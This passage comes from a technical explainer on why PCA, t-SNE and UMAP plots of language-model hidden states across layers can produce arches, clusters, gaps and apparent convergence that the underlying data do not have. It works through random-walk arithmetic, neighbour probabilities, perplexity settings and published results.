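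Moore and Ahmed then looked for a measure that does distinguish few dimensions from many. In a high-dimensional walk, the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. In a low-dimensional walk, the growth is much more irregular because the path often doubles back. The squared distances between the virus's yearly averages grew almost linearly with the number of years between them. Moore and Ahmed compared this with 10,000 simulated walks for each number of dimensions and concluded that fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely and that 30 or more was quite possible. The result does not establish that the virus moves at random, because they found that walks that avoid their own past, as a virus under pressure from immunity might, behave much the same when there are many dimensions.

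The first component's share of the variance does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of walk. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, it averaged around 60% regardless of the true number of dimensions, though it varied more from walk to walk when there were few. To tell the walks apart, they found the axes from the first half of a walk and then measured the variance along those axes in short stretches of the second half. With this method, a walk that moved equally in 100 dimensions had roughly equal variance on every axis. In another walk, 14 of the 100 dimensions had a hundred times the variance of the rest, and those 14 stood out clearly. Ordinary PCA had put most of the variance of both walks in the first component.

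### Smoothness and shifts are enough

PCA also produces waves from paths that are not random walks. If the similarity between two points depends mainly on how many steps separate them, and fades as that number grows, the rows of G all have nearly the same pattern, shifted sideways from one row to the next. The eigenvectors of such a table are close to waves. Almost any quantity that changes gradually has similarities that behave this way.

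PCA can produce oscillating components from data that do not oscillate. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) examines this effect in neuroscience. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that the effect arises when signals are smooth in time or space, or contain the same brief event at shifted times. They add that PCA gives wave patterns on natural images for a similar reason, so many different data sets can have similar components.

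*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) derived how shifts in timing between neurons affect the components. The method first separates neural activity by what it depends on, such as a stimulus or the animal's decision, and then looks for components of each part. In recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys comparing two vibrations, the second and third decision components looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one. Kobak and colleagues suspected that this was an artefact. Most of the neurons came from different recording sessions, so the same response could start slightly earlier in one neuron than in another.

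To see how this creates components, suppose that all neurons carry a single signal z(t), a bump that rises and falls. Neuron i has it with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The first term follows the bump and the second follows its slope, z′(t), which is positive on the way up and negative on the way down. Because the shifts differ from neuron to neuron, the two terms point in different directions across the population, and PCA finds two components where there was one signal. Larger shifts add more components. The supplement to *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulates the same effect with neurons that have identical bell-shaped responses but random delays. The first two components traced a horseshoe.

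PCA makes a single shifted signal look like several, which is the opposite of its error with the random walk, where it makes many dimensions look like a few. In a language model, the equivalent of a shifted signal would be one change that reaches some dimensions of the hidden state a few layers earlier than others. A second component that peaks midway through the layers could then be a by-product of this uneven timing.

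### From random walks to layers

The residual stream follows the same formula as the walk, with each layer's update as a step. The updates aren't random, since the model's weights and the input determine them completely, but the derivation used only the lengths of the steps and the angles between them. A model would therefore produce the same arch if each layer did something useful in a direction that no other layer used.

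In the 33-point example, the first component grows from layer to layer and the second peaks in the middle layers and then falls back, though no two separate processes produce these patterns. The first component is the combination of all 32 updates that spreads the points out most, and the second is the next best combination. A reader who saw the same patterns in a plot of hidden states and called the first "commitment to an answer" and the second "abstract processing" could therefore be naming processes that don't exist. The arch may also partly explain the smooth curves in Liu and colleagues' joint fits.

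Real hidden states differ from this idealised path in several ways. The first, the number of layers, matters little. A 12-layer model gives 13 points, and the first two components of a walk of that length hold 77% of the variance instead of 76%, so a short path looks, if anything, slightly more low-dimensional.

The lengths of the updates matter more. Hidden states grow with depth and jump in length in the last block, which suggests that later updates are larger. If three orthogonal steps of equal length join four points, the first component holds 68% of the variance and the second turns midway between the second and third points. If the steps have lengths 1, 2 and 4, the first component's share rises to 82% and the turn moves to the third point, just before the longest step. A late turn may therefore mean only that the late updates are large, which the analyst can check by measuring them.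 One very long final update can dominate the first component and leave all the earlier layers bunched at one end of the plot.

Scaling every vector to unit length does not remove the arch. If each update is at right angles to the current state, the cosine similarity between an earlier and a later layer is the earlier vector's length divided by the later one's. If the vectors also grow by 5% per layer, neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and layers ten apart have one of 0.61. Similarity then depends only on the gap between layers, which is the condition that produces waves.

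Each update may also partly repeat the last, which makes the path smoother. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that this moves variance towards the first components in a path of limited length, but that the effect disappears for very long paths.

Updates can also partly undo what is already there. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled this as a walk with a pull towards a fixed point, which removes a fraction α of the distance to that point at every step:

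xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

If α is 1, each position is independent of the last, and the variance is spread almost evenly over the components. If α is smaller, a path that starts at the fixed point moves away from it until the pull balances the random steps, at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths. In many dimensions, the path then wanders around a sphere of that radius and almost never returns to the centre. With a pull of 10% per step, the radius is about 2.3 step lengths and the path gets there after about five steps. With a pull of 1%, it takes about 50 steps, which is more than the number of layers in most models of this size. Over 32 layers, such a path would look much like a walk with no pull.

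Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if every step of a long walk includes the same constant drift, the first component picks out that drift. For example, if each of the 32 updates moves one unit in a common direction and one unit in its own orthogonal direction, the first component holds about 98% of the variance and reflects the shared drift. The second holds less than 1% and still has exactly the same U shape as without drift, with its turn at layer 16. The turn along the second component may therefore be an artifact even when the steady growth along the first is real.

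Their paper compares random walks with a real network's path through training, not through its layers. They followed the roughly 25 million parameters of ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network, over 150,000 training steps. Each component's share of the variance resembled that of a random walk with a strong drift. The plotted paths from the middle of training looked almost like those of a pure random walk, but with extra variance along the first component. The walk with a pull was the better match for a simple linear model trained on small images.

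The last difference is that analysts usually fit PCA to many sentences together. If 50 sentences started from the same point and then had unrelated updates, no two components could hold more than about 3% of the variance. If the first two components of a joint fit hold most of the variance, that is evidence that the sentences share much of their movement or fall into groups that differ greatly. When all the sentences follow one arch, the plot mostly shows the layer effect, which is what they have in common at each depth. The arch's turn halfway through the model is still the shape that PCA gives to a single path.

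### When a turning point is real

A turn is not necessarily an artefact. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a good case for a real one in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small two-layer transformers to continue lists of number pairs, where each list follows a hidden linear rule (a task). Some models saw only one task during training, some saw up to 32,768, and one saw an unlimited supply. The two ideal solutions are to memorise the training tasks or to use ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks.

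Each path in this study follows a model through training. At each of 2,203 checkpoints, Carroll and colleagues recorded a model's predictions on 512 fixed lists, and they fitted PCA to all the models together. Models trained on few tasks moved straight towards the memorising solution, and those trained on many towards ridge regression. The paths of models trained on an intermediate number of tasks first bent towards ridge regression, then turned away to the memorising solution. The researchers left the points for the two ideal solutions out of the fit and projected them onto the plot afterwards.

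Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points in such plots need not reflect anything meaningful, citing the results on random walks. They trust theirs only because it agrees with a separate measurement, the models' error on new tasks. For the in-between models, this error fell and then rose again, and it was lowest at the turn along the second component. The error was measured on different lists than the ones used for PCA, so the agreement did not come from using the same data. The lowest error also came later in models with more tasks, after about 2,600 of 150,000 training steps with 16 tasks and about 14,700 with 128. A turn that came only from the arithmetic of PCA would not be expected to follow the error from one model to the next.

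The two components in this plot explain 27.5% of the variance, far less than the 76% they would explain for a random walk, whose steps carry no meaning. A low share is expected when PCA fits many different paths at once. The comparison also confirms that explained variance is a poor guide to whether a shape is worth interpreting.

Carroll and colleagues' plots depended on which checkpoints they used. The main analysis combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training. When they used only the evenly spaced ones, the curves changed enough to suggest that other kinds of variation had become dominant. They regard the first component as a kind of clock for the model's development that captures both quiet periods and rapid change. A turn halfway along this clock can fall early or late when measured in training steps, much as the turn moved towards the longest step in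 the four-point example.

Comparable support for a layerwise plot would have to come from outside the projection. If the second component turns at layer 20, the analyst could check whether a separately measured quantity also changes course there, such as how well the final answer can be predicted from each layer. The analyst could also compare the turn with those of artificial paths whose updates have the same lengths. If the turn came at layer 12 for one kind of sentence and at layer 20 for another, it would be harder to attribute to PCA, as long as the updates for both kinds grow in the same way with depth.

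## What does t-SNE keep, and what does it invent?

t-SNE keeps track of which points are near neighbours, and it is good at finding compact groups. Other things that readers see in its plots, such as the size of a group, the gap between two groups or a break in a path, may come from the method itself. Because t-SNE has no fixed projection, each point's position on the page depends on all the others.

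### From distances to neighbour probabilities

The method first converts distances in the full space into probabilities. For each point xᵢ, every other point xⱼ receives a share that shrinks with distance along a Gaussian (a bell curve):

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except xᵢ, so the shares add up to 1. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how fast the shares fall with distance from xᵢ. When σᵢ is small, the nearest few points have nearly all of the total share, and when it is large, the shares are almost equal.

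The analyst doesn't choose σᵢ directly but sets a single perplexity for the whole plot. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the shares, and it works as a count of effective neighbours. Four equal shares of 0.25 have a perplexity of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have one of about 2.6. For each point, the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity. It then averages the two directions, so that each pair of points has one number:

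pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

### From probabilities to positions

Each pair also has a probability on the page, which depends on the positions yᵢ and yⱼ:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum covers all pairs. This is a Student-t curve, which falls much more slowly than a Gaussian. The slow fall compensates for a lack of room. In thousands of dimensions, a point can have dozens of neighbours that are all equally far from it and from each other, but in a plane it can have only two. With the Student-t curve, moderately distant points can move well apart on the page at little cost.

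The algorithm looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds about 0.23 to this sum. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 changes it by only −0.02, although it also leaves less probability for other pairs. The penalty is therefore large for separating true neighbours and fairly small for putting non-neighbours side by side.

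The positions usually start at random in a tiny area and then move in small steps. Each step pulls every point towards the others in proportion to p and pushes it away in proportion to q. *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) describes early exaggeration, which multiplies all the pᵢⱼ by a constant in the first phase. The original 2008 paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and a widely used later program used a factor of 12 for 250 steps. The stronger pull creates tight clumps that can still move past each other. Afterwards the algorithm returns to the true pᵢⱼ and stops at a local minimum, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

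### Why size, gaps and density carry little information

Suppose one group of sentences is ten times as spread out as another, and the two are far apart. t-SNE uses bandwidths ten times as large in the spread-out group, so the distances divided by the bandwidths, and therefore the probabilities, are the same in both groups. The plot then shows two groups of equal size. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots this case, and the two clusters come out about the same size. Because the bandwidths adjust region by region, t-SNE also evens out differences in density within a single cloud.

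The gaps between groups in a t-SNE plot can also mislead. Once two groups are several bandwidths apart, the probabilities between them are practically zero, so moving the groups farther apart changes almost nothing. When Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another, the clusters looked equidistant at low perplexities. A perplexity of 50 gave roughly the right layout, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did.

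For a small case we can calculate the gap exactly. Take 20 sentences in two groups of ten, with a squared distance of 1 between any two sentences in the same group and 9 between any two in different groups. Each sentence gives a member of the other group a share that is w times the share of a member of its own group, where

w = exp(−(9 − 1) / 2σ²)

At a perplexity of 10, w comes out at about 0.02. If all the sentences in a group sit on one spot and the two spots are a distance g apart, the corresponding ratio on the page is 1/(1 + g²). The two ratios match when

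g = √(1/w − 1)

which is about 7.1. The KL divergence is then zero, so no map can be better. In the best possible map, then, sentences that are a distance of 1 apart in the full space lie on top of each other. If we raise the perplexity to 15, w rises to about 0.22 and the gap shrinks to 1.9, though the sentences haven't changed. Real groups keep some width on the page because their internal distances vary, but the gap still depends on the perplexity in this way.

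### When the clusters are recovered

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that, under three assumptions, t-SNE's early exaggeration phase shrinks each cluster exponentially fast to a small ball. The ball's size depends on how much probability the cluster's points assign to other clusters. The first assumption is that every pair in the same cluster has a pᵢⱼ of at least a tenth of what it would be if each point divided its probability equally within its cluster. The other two are that the exaggeration factor and step size suit the number of points, and that the starting positions lie in a small square. The proof doesn't rule out two clusters landing on the same spot, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely with a random start.

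Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, did prove separation. They assumed that no cluster is much smaller than average and that the clusters are "spherical" and "well-separated". More precisely, each cluster has a typical squared distance b, and there is one number γ for the whole data set, such that

- no two points in a cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each point has more than half of its cluster within b
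- points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two b's.

With high probability, early exaggeration then places any two points of a cluster at most half as far from each other in the map as either is from any point outside the cluster.

The condition compares the separation between clusters with how much the distances inside a cluster vary, not with how large they are, so it can hold for groups that hardly differ in distance. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, Arora and colleagues need the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while each cloud has a radius of about √d. In 4,096 dimensions, the centres would be 8 apart and the radius would be 64. The squared distance is about 8,192 between two points in the same cloud and about 8,256 between two points in different clouds, so the distances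 differ by about 0.4%. The guarantee helps anyone looking for faint groups, but it also means that clear clusters in the plot can come from very small differences in the model.

These conditions often fail on real data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked both sets of conditions on data with known groups, and no data set met them in full. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within a cluster had a probability below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum. For two interlocking crescents, the figure was 92%. Points at opposite ends of a long or curved cluster are not neighbours, so t-SNE gives them a probability close to zero.

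The same paper presents five data sets in which t-SNE misses the groups. In three of these, including one with 58,000 measurements from the space shuttle, the maps show many small pieces inside one large diamond. Changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 didn't help, and better optimisation algorithms often lowered the KL divergence without revealing the groups. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, produced clear groups, but its maps had a higher KL divergence. Yang, Chen and Corander conclude that the problem is t-SNE's objective rather than poor optimisation.

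### The same map from very different distances

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that one can't infer the strength of a clustering from the map. Their proof uses a simple property of the neighbour probabilities. If we add a constant C to every squared distance, each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) gains the same factor:

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

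The factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The perplexity search also finds the same σᵢ as before. All later steps use only the probabilities, so the same starting positions produce the same map.

In the example with 20 sentences, adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 within groups and 1,009 between them. We can build such data by giving each sentence its own extra dimension, in which it has the value √500 (about 22.4) and all other sentences have 0. Any two sentences then differ by √500 in two of the extra dimensions, which adds 500 + 500 to their squared distance. This takes 20 extra dimensions, which fit easily in a model with thousands.

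The table compares the two versions. The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each point, it is the average distance to the nearest other group minus the average distance to the point's own group, divided by the larger of the two distances.

| | Original | With private coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a group | 1 | 31.64 |
| Distance between groups | 3 | 31.76 |
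| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Variance on the first principal component | 82% | 5.7% |
| Gap in the best t-SNE map, perplexity 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

PCA would also separate the groups in both versions, but a reader could tell from the drop in explained variance that the groups account for little of the variation. A reader can't tell this from the t-SNE map, or even from its KL divergence, which is zero in both versions.

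Bergam and colleagues show that every clustered data set has an "impostor" with the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. Tiny changes in the distances can also produce completely different maps. Starting from 200 points that were all equally far apart, they changed the squared distances by at most about 1% and got very different maps, including some with clear clusters.

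An impostor has the same order of neighbours as the original, so the t-SNE map correctly shows which points are nearest to each other and is wrong only about how much nearer they are. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even be useful, because noise in many dimensions adds roughly such a constant, and t-SNE can find the groups despite it. But hidden states may well contain something like private coordinates, for instance a part that reflects a sentence's exact wording. If those parts are large, two groups of sentences can look far apart in the plot even though almost all of the distance between any two sentences has nothing to do with the groups.

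The match is exact only if the private coordinates all have the same length. A sentence with a much longer one would be far from all the others and would lose its weight as their neighbour. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many analysts do, also breaks the exact match. But in Bergam and colleagues' tests, data sets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps after that step.

### How one point can hide two groups, and how outliers disappear

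Adding a single point can also make clusters vanish. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the clusters disappeared. In many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than any of their neighbours are. If many points are all a distance of 1 from each other, each is about 0.71 from their mean. t-SNE therefore gives the mean a large share of every point's probability, which pulls the points together. An analyst could erase groups this way by adding the average of all sentences to the table as a reference mark before running t-SNE.

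Outliers have the opposite problem, because they look too ordinary. However far away a point lies, its shares p(j|i) still add up to 1, so t-SNE always gives it neighbours and pulls it towards them on the map. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large data set, no t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (taken as at least one unit for very compact maps). In their experiments, the separation was rarely more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE could also mix the very long hidden states at the start of a text in with the rest.

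A test on sentence representations had similar results. The data were 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented as a 1,024-dimensional vector from the language model RoBERTa. When Bergam and colleagues added 220 points between the topics, the map's silhouette score fell by half. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the clusters.

### One map per layer

A common layerwise figure shows a row of panels, each a separate t-SNE map of the same sentences at one layer. These panels can't show whether the sentences move closer together overall. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged, because t-SNE scales its bandwidths to match. If every distance at layer 25 were a tenth of what it was at layer 5, the two panels would be identical, given the same perplexity and starting positions.

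The added constant can also hide the opposite change, in which the groups become less distinct. Suppose the 20 sentences begin as in the first column of the table and each gains a coordinate of its own over the next ten layers. The silhouette score drops from 0.67 to 0.004, so the groups are barely separated relative to the distances between sentences, yet the panels show the same two tight clusters throughout. A cluster that looks tighter in a later panel is therefore not evidence that its sentences have moved closer together, although papers sometimes use such panels to argue that they have.

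Positions also can't be compared from panel to panel. Rotating or reflecting a map leaves q unchanged, and a new random start can arrange the clusters differently. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) made separate maps of the weights of models of different sizes during training. They centred the maps and rotated one by 180 degrees to line it up with the others, but still judged the relative positions and orientations meaningless.

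Changes between panels can be meaningful when they alter which points are next to each other, as with the mixing of languages in Qwen2's middle layers. An analyst can check such a change by counting neighbours in the full space.

### One map for all layers

In a joint map of all the layers, the picture depends on whether a sentence's hidden state at one layer is closer to the same sentence's states at nearby layers or to other sentences' states at the same layer.

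Suppose that each layer moves a sentence's state by a distance of 1 in a new direction, as in the random walk of the previous section, so that states m layers apart have a squared distance of m. If any two sentences have a squared distance of 9 at every layer, each state is closer to its own sentence's states up to eight layers away than to any state of another sentence, and the map tends to show one strand per sentence. If the squared distance between sentences is 0.5, each state is closer to the other sentences' states at the same layer than to its own sentence's state at the next layer, and the map tends to show one island per layer. The same kind of steady movement can therefore produce a map that suggests sentences keep their identity or one that suggests they move together in stages.

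Perplexity also affects the plot. With 20 sentences and 33 points on each path, there are 19 other states at a given state's layer and 32 others on its path. At a perplexity of 10, the state's neighbourhood fits inside its layer's island. A perplexity of 30 is too large for that, so the neighbourhood must spread to adjacent layers, and the islands may join into a chain.

Distances between sentences often change with depth, so a path may begin among islands and end as a strand. The map then switches from one pattern to the other partway through, even if the hidden states change gradually. The adaptive bandwidths also make convergence or divergence harder to see in a joint map, because they enlarge the layers where the sentences are close together and shrink those where they are spread out.

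A joint t-SNE map can also break a continuous path. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) studied where t-SNE would place one extra point if all the others stayed fixed. They generated 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds and moved the extra point along the line from one centre to the other. They found that t-SNE's placement is discontinuous, so a small movement in the full space can cause a jump in the plot. Points that belong about equally to both clouds end up on one side or the other, and the overlap looks like a clean gap. PCA can't cause such jumps because its projection is continuous. In a layerwise plot, a jump of this kind would look like a sudden change between two layers.

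t-SNE can tangle or break even simple curves. Linderman and Steinerberger ran standard t-SNE on a straight line in three dimensions, and the random start left it tangled. Wattenberg and colleagues tried a trefoil knot, a single closed loop. At a perplexity of 2, three of five runs broke the loop in different places, while at a perplexity of 50 all five runs looked the same. The guarantees for clusters don't help here, because a strand of 33 layers is far from spherical, with neighbouring points one step apart and its ends 32 steps apart.

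Kishino and colleagues used t-SNE to map the layers of 50 language models, though they plotted log-probabilities instead of hidden states. They converted each layer's hidden states directly into word scores, so they could treat the layer as a model of its own and describe it by the log-probabilities it gives to 10,000 texts. In the joint map, the models' paths through the layers group by model family.

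They also mapped training checkpoints of the Pythia family of models in the same way, and in two dimensions some of the paths appear to jump. The obvious jumps disappeared in three dimensions, and the researchers attribute them to the lack of room in two. The three-dimensional map showed a spiral late in the training of one model. Each turn of the spiral grew longer as they raised the perplexity, a plot setting, from 20 to 50. A real cycle in training would not depend on that setting, so they regard the spiral mainly as an artefact.

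### A few dozen sentences

Most of the theory assumes thousands of points, but a per-layer map may contain only 20 or 40 sentences. With so few points, the perplexity may be too high. In the example with two groups of ten, w reaches 1 when the perplexity is 19, and the gap between the groups falls to zero. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) prove more generally that the best map puts every point in the same place if the perplexity is at least n − 1 or if all the points are equally far apart. A common perplexity of 30 is therefore too high for 20 sentences. The software will still produce a picture, but its shape depends on where the program started and stopped.

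Li and Mossel also found a near-collapse in a less contrived case. For random points on a sphere in many dimensions, with the same fixed bandwidth for every point, the best map squeezes almost all the points into a tiny area. Plotting software enlarges that area to fill the frame, which hides the collapse from the reader. This result describes the best possible map, while actual runs stop at a local minimum. In their numerical examples, t-SNE could still separate two halves of a sphere within the small area. The arrangement inside each half was much less reliable, because most points had neighbours in the plot that were not close to them originally.

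If the perplexity is too low, t-SNE creates groups from noise. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map showed dramatic clumps. Liu, Ma and Zhong call this kind of break-up a fracture and found more fractures at lower perplexities. With 20 sentences, there is little room between a perplexity that is too high and one that is too low, because 5 makes each neighbourhood a quarter of the data and 2 risks fractures.

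Each sentence also affects the map more when the set is small. Liu, Ma and Zhong measured how much a map changes when one point is removed. With 1,000 points, the average change was 4 to 7% of the map's size, and it generally shrank as the number of points grew. The change is likely to be larger with 30 sentences, where one unusual sentence is among the nearest neighbours of many others.

Early exaggeration needs different settings too. According to Linderman and Steinerberger, the process breaks down if the exaggeration factor times the step size is larger than roughly the number of points. The usual factor of 12 and step size of 200 give 2,400. By this rule, a map of 40 sentences with a factor of 12 would need a step size of about 3, at least in the plain form of the algorithm that they analysed.

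Analysts can vary the perplexity, the choice of sentences, and the seed, which sets the random starting positions. Features that appear in only some runs are not worth interpreting, and even those that appear in every run may still mislead, since the two versions of the 20-sentence example give the same map for every seed.

### UMAP and better starting points

UMAP has similar aims to t-SNE. It connects each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, weights the connections, and arranges the points on the page so that their weights there match. It measures the mismatch with cross-entropy, whereas t-SNE uses the KL divergence. The number of neighbours serves the same purpose as perplexity in t-SNE. Before computing the weights, UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour from the distances to all its neighbours, so, like t-SNE, it largely ignores distance that those neighbours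 have in common.

In Bergam and colleagues' comparisons, UMAP drew the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions. Adding a single point disrupted UMAP's plots less than t-SNE's, but adding several could still change the clusters considerably. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE usually leaves them at the edge. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns that UMAP offers no guarantee of faithfulness and advises readers to test by experiment whatever a UMAP plot suggests.

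Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used methods of this kind and compared the papers' tasks with earlier tests of what each method does well. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances, densities or how well labelled classes separate. Bergam and colleagues' results are evidence against using them to find outliers. About 44% of the reviewed papers didn't explain why they chose their method.

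Jeon and colleagues also report a common recommendation to start both methods from a PCA plot instead of random positions. This makes the result more reproducible and the large-scale layout more likely to resemble the data. But it doesn't change the neighbour probabilities, so sizes and gaps are no more informative, and the table's two data sets can still produce the same map.

Aligned versions of UMAP fit the maps for all layers together and add a penalty when the same sentence moves far from one map to the next. This prevents arbitrary rotations and makes a sentence easier to follow by eye. But the penalty also smooths the paths, so a smooth path is not evidence that the model changes its representations gradually.

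## How can a plot show convergence that the hidden states do not have?

When two sentences' paths run together in a plot, their hidden states have come closer along the plot's axes. In the full space, the hidden states may be moving apart in directions the plot leaves out. They may also be converging by one measure and diverging by another, so it helps to define "converge" before judging a plot.

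### Five meanings of "converge"

Let hᵢₖ be the vector of sentence i at layer k, and let Nᵢₖ be the set of m sentences whose vectors at that layer are nearest to hᵢₖ by Euclidean distance. We can then write four kinds of convergence as averages over pairs of sentences.

| Claim | Measure at layer k | Convergence means | If all vectors double in length | If we add the same vector to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
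| Smaller distance | D = mean of ‖hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ‖ | D falls | D doubles | no change |
| Tighter group | R = D within groups ÷ D between groups | R falls | no change | no change |
| Smaller angle | C = mean of hᵢₖ · hⱼₖ ÷ (‖hᵢₖ‖ ‖hⱼₖ‖) | C rises | no change | C changes |
| More shared neighbours | O = mean of (number of sentences in both Nᵢₖ and Nⱼₖ) ÷ m | O rises | no change | no change |

These measures can move in opposite directions. If the mean distance within groups grows from 1 to 2 while the mean distance between groups grows from 2 to 10, R falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The groups have become more compact relative to the distance between them, although the members of each group are, on average, twice as far apart.

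The fifth meaning, which the word "attractor" implies, is that a state returns to where it was after a disturbance. Measuring undisturbed paths cannot establish this.

### An axis from the first layer

Two sentences might have the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) at the first layer. They differ only in the first coordinate, so PCA picks that as its main axis. Later layers move them to (0.5, 0, 5) and (−0.5, 0, −5). If the analyst keeps the first layer's axis, the plot shows their distance falling from 4 to 1, but the true distance has grown from 4 to √(1² + 10²), or about 10. The angle between the vectors stays at 180°, because they point in opposite directions at both layers.

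The plot leaves out the third coordinate, where the sentences didn't differ at first. One warning sign is a drop in the share of each layer's variance along the axis, which here falls from 100% at the first layer to about 1% at the later one.

A plot can hide differences between languages even when its components hold a high share of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, through 21 models. In the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3-3B and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two principal components held 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages seemed most mixed. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the language. Across a broad band of layers, it did no better than chance when it used only the principal components,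 but it was right 96 to 99% of the time when it used only the directions that PCA had discarded.

A PCA plot of these layers would therefore show the languages merging, and its explained variance would be very high. The remaining 2% of the variance is enough to tell ten languages apart because a classifier can use small differences if they are consistent compared with the other variation in the same directions.

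Languages do mix as neighbours in Qwen3-8B, although its hidden states still clearly encode each token's language. Holmström and colleagues also used a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how often a token's five nearest neighbours in the full space include other languages, and how many languages they cover. The score peaked at 0.63 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.15 in OPT-6.7B, a model trained mainly on English.

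### Longer vectors, smaller angles

Suppose that two sentences start as vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, and end as vectors of length 20 that are 10 degrees apart. For two vectors of equal length r at an angle θ,

distance = 2r · sin(θ/2)

The distance between the two sentences' hidden states grows from 2 × 1 × sin 30° = 1 at the start to 2 × 20 × sin 5°, or about 3.5, at the end. Their cosine similarity also rises, from 0.5 to 0.98, because the vectors point in increasingly similar directions. If the analyst plots the vectors at their natural length, the paths spread out, but if the analyst first scales them to unit length, they draw together, from a distance of 1 to about 0.17.

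Hidden states in real models often grow longer from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that hidden states in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which multiplies their length by almost five. If two states started that stretch 60 degrees apart, the angle between them would have to shrink to about 12 degrees to keep the distance between them constant. In most of the other models they compared, length also grew exponentially over many layers, but in some it fell.

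One proposed explanation for the residual stream's growth across layers is normalisation. Each block receives a rescaled copy of the stream, which makes it hard for the model to cancel old content exactly. It may be easier to write new content slightly larger so that it outweighs the old. Some newer designs limit this growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several, including one that scales down the inputs to deeper blocks more strongly. Because the amount of growth differs between models, raw distances are hard to compare between them.

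Normalisation is another reason to prefer angles to raw distances. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next block's computation depends far more on a state's direction than on its length. In the example, the two vectors the next block receives would be more alike than before, whatever the raw distance between the states.

But a model can treat two states differently even when the angle between them is small. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tracked the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the hidden states of each pair. The median distance rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in late layers before rising again in the last layer. The study also converted the states at each layer into scores for the next word, which moved apart too but did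 not come back together in the late layers.

### A component that all sentences share

Scaling to unit length solves the problem of growing vectors but creates another when all the vectors have a large part in common. Suppose each sentence's vector is the sum of a shared vector μ and a part of its own with length 10, and all these parts are at right angles to μ and to each other. Any two sentences then have a cosine similarity of

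‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + 10²)

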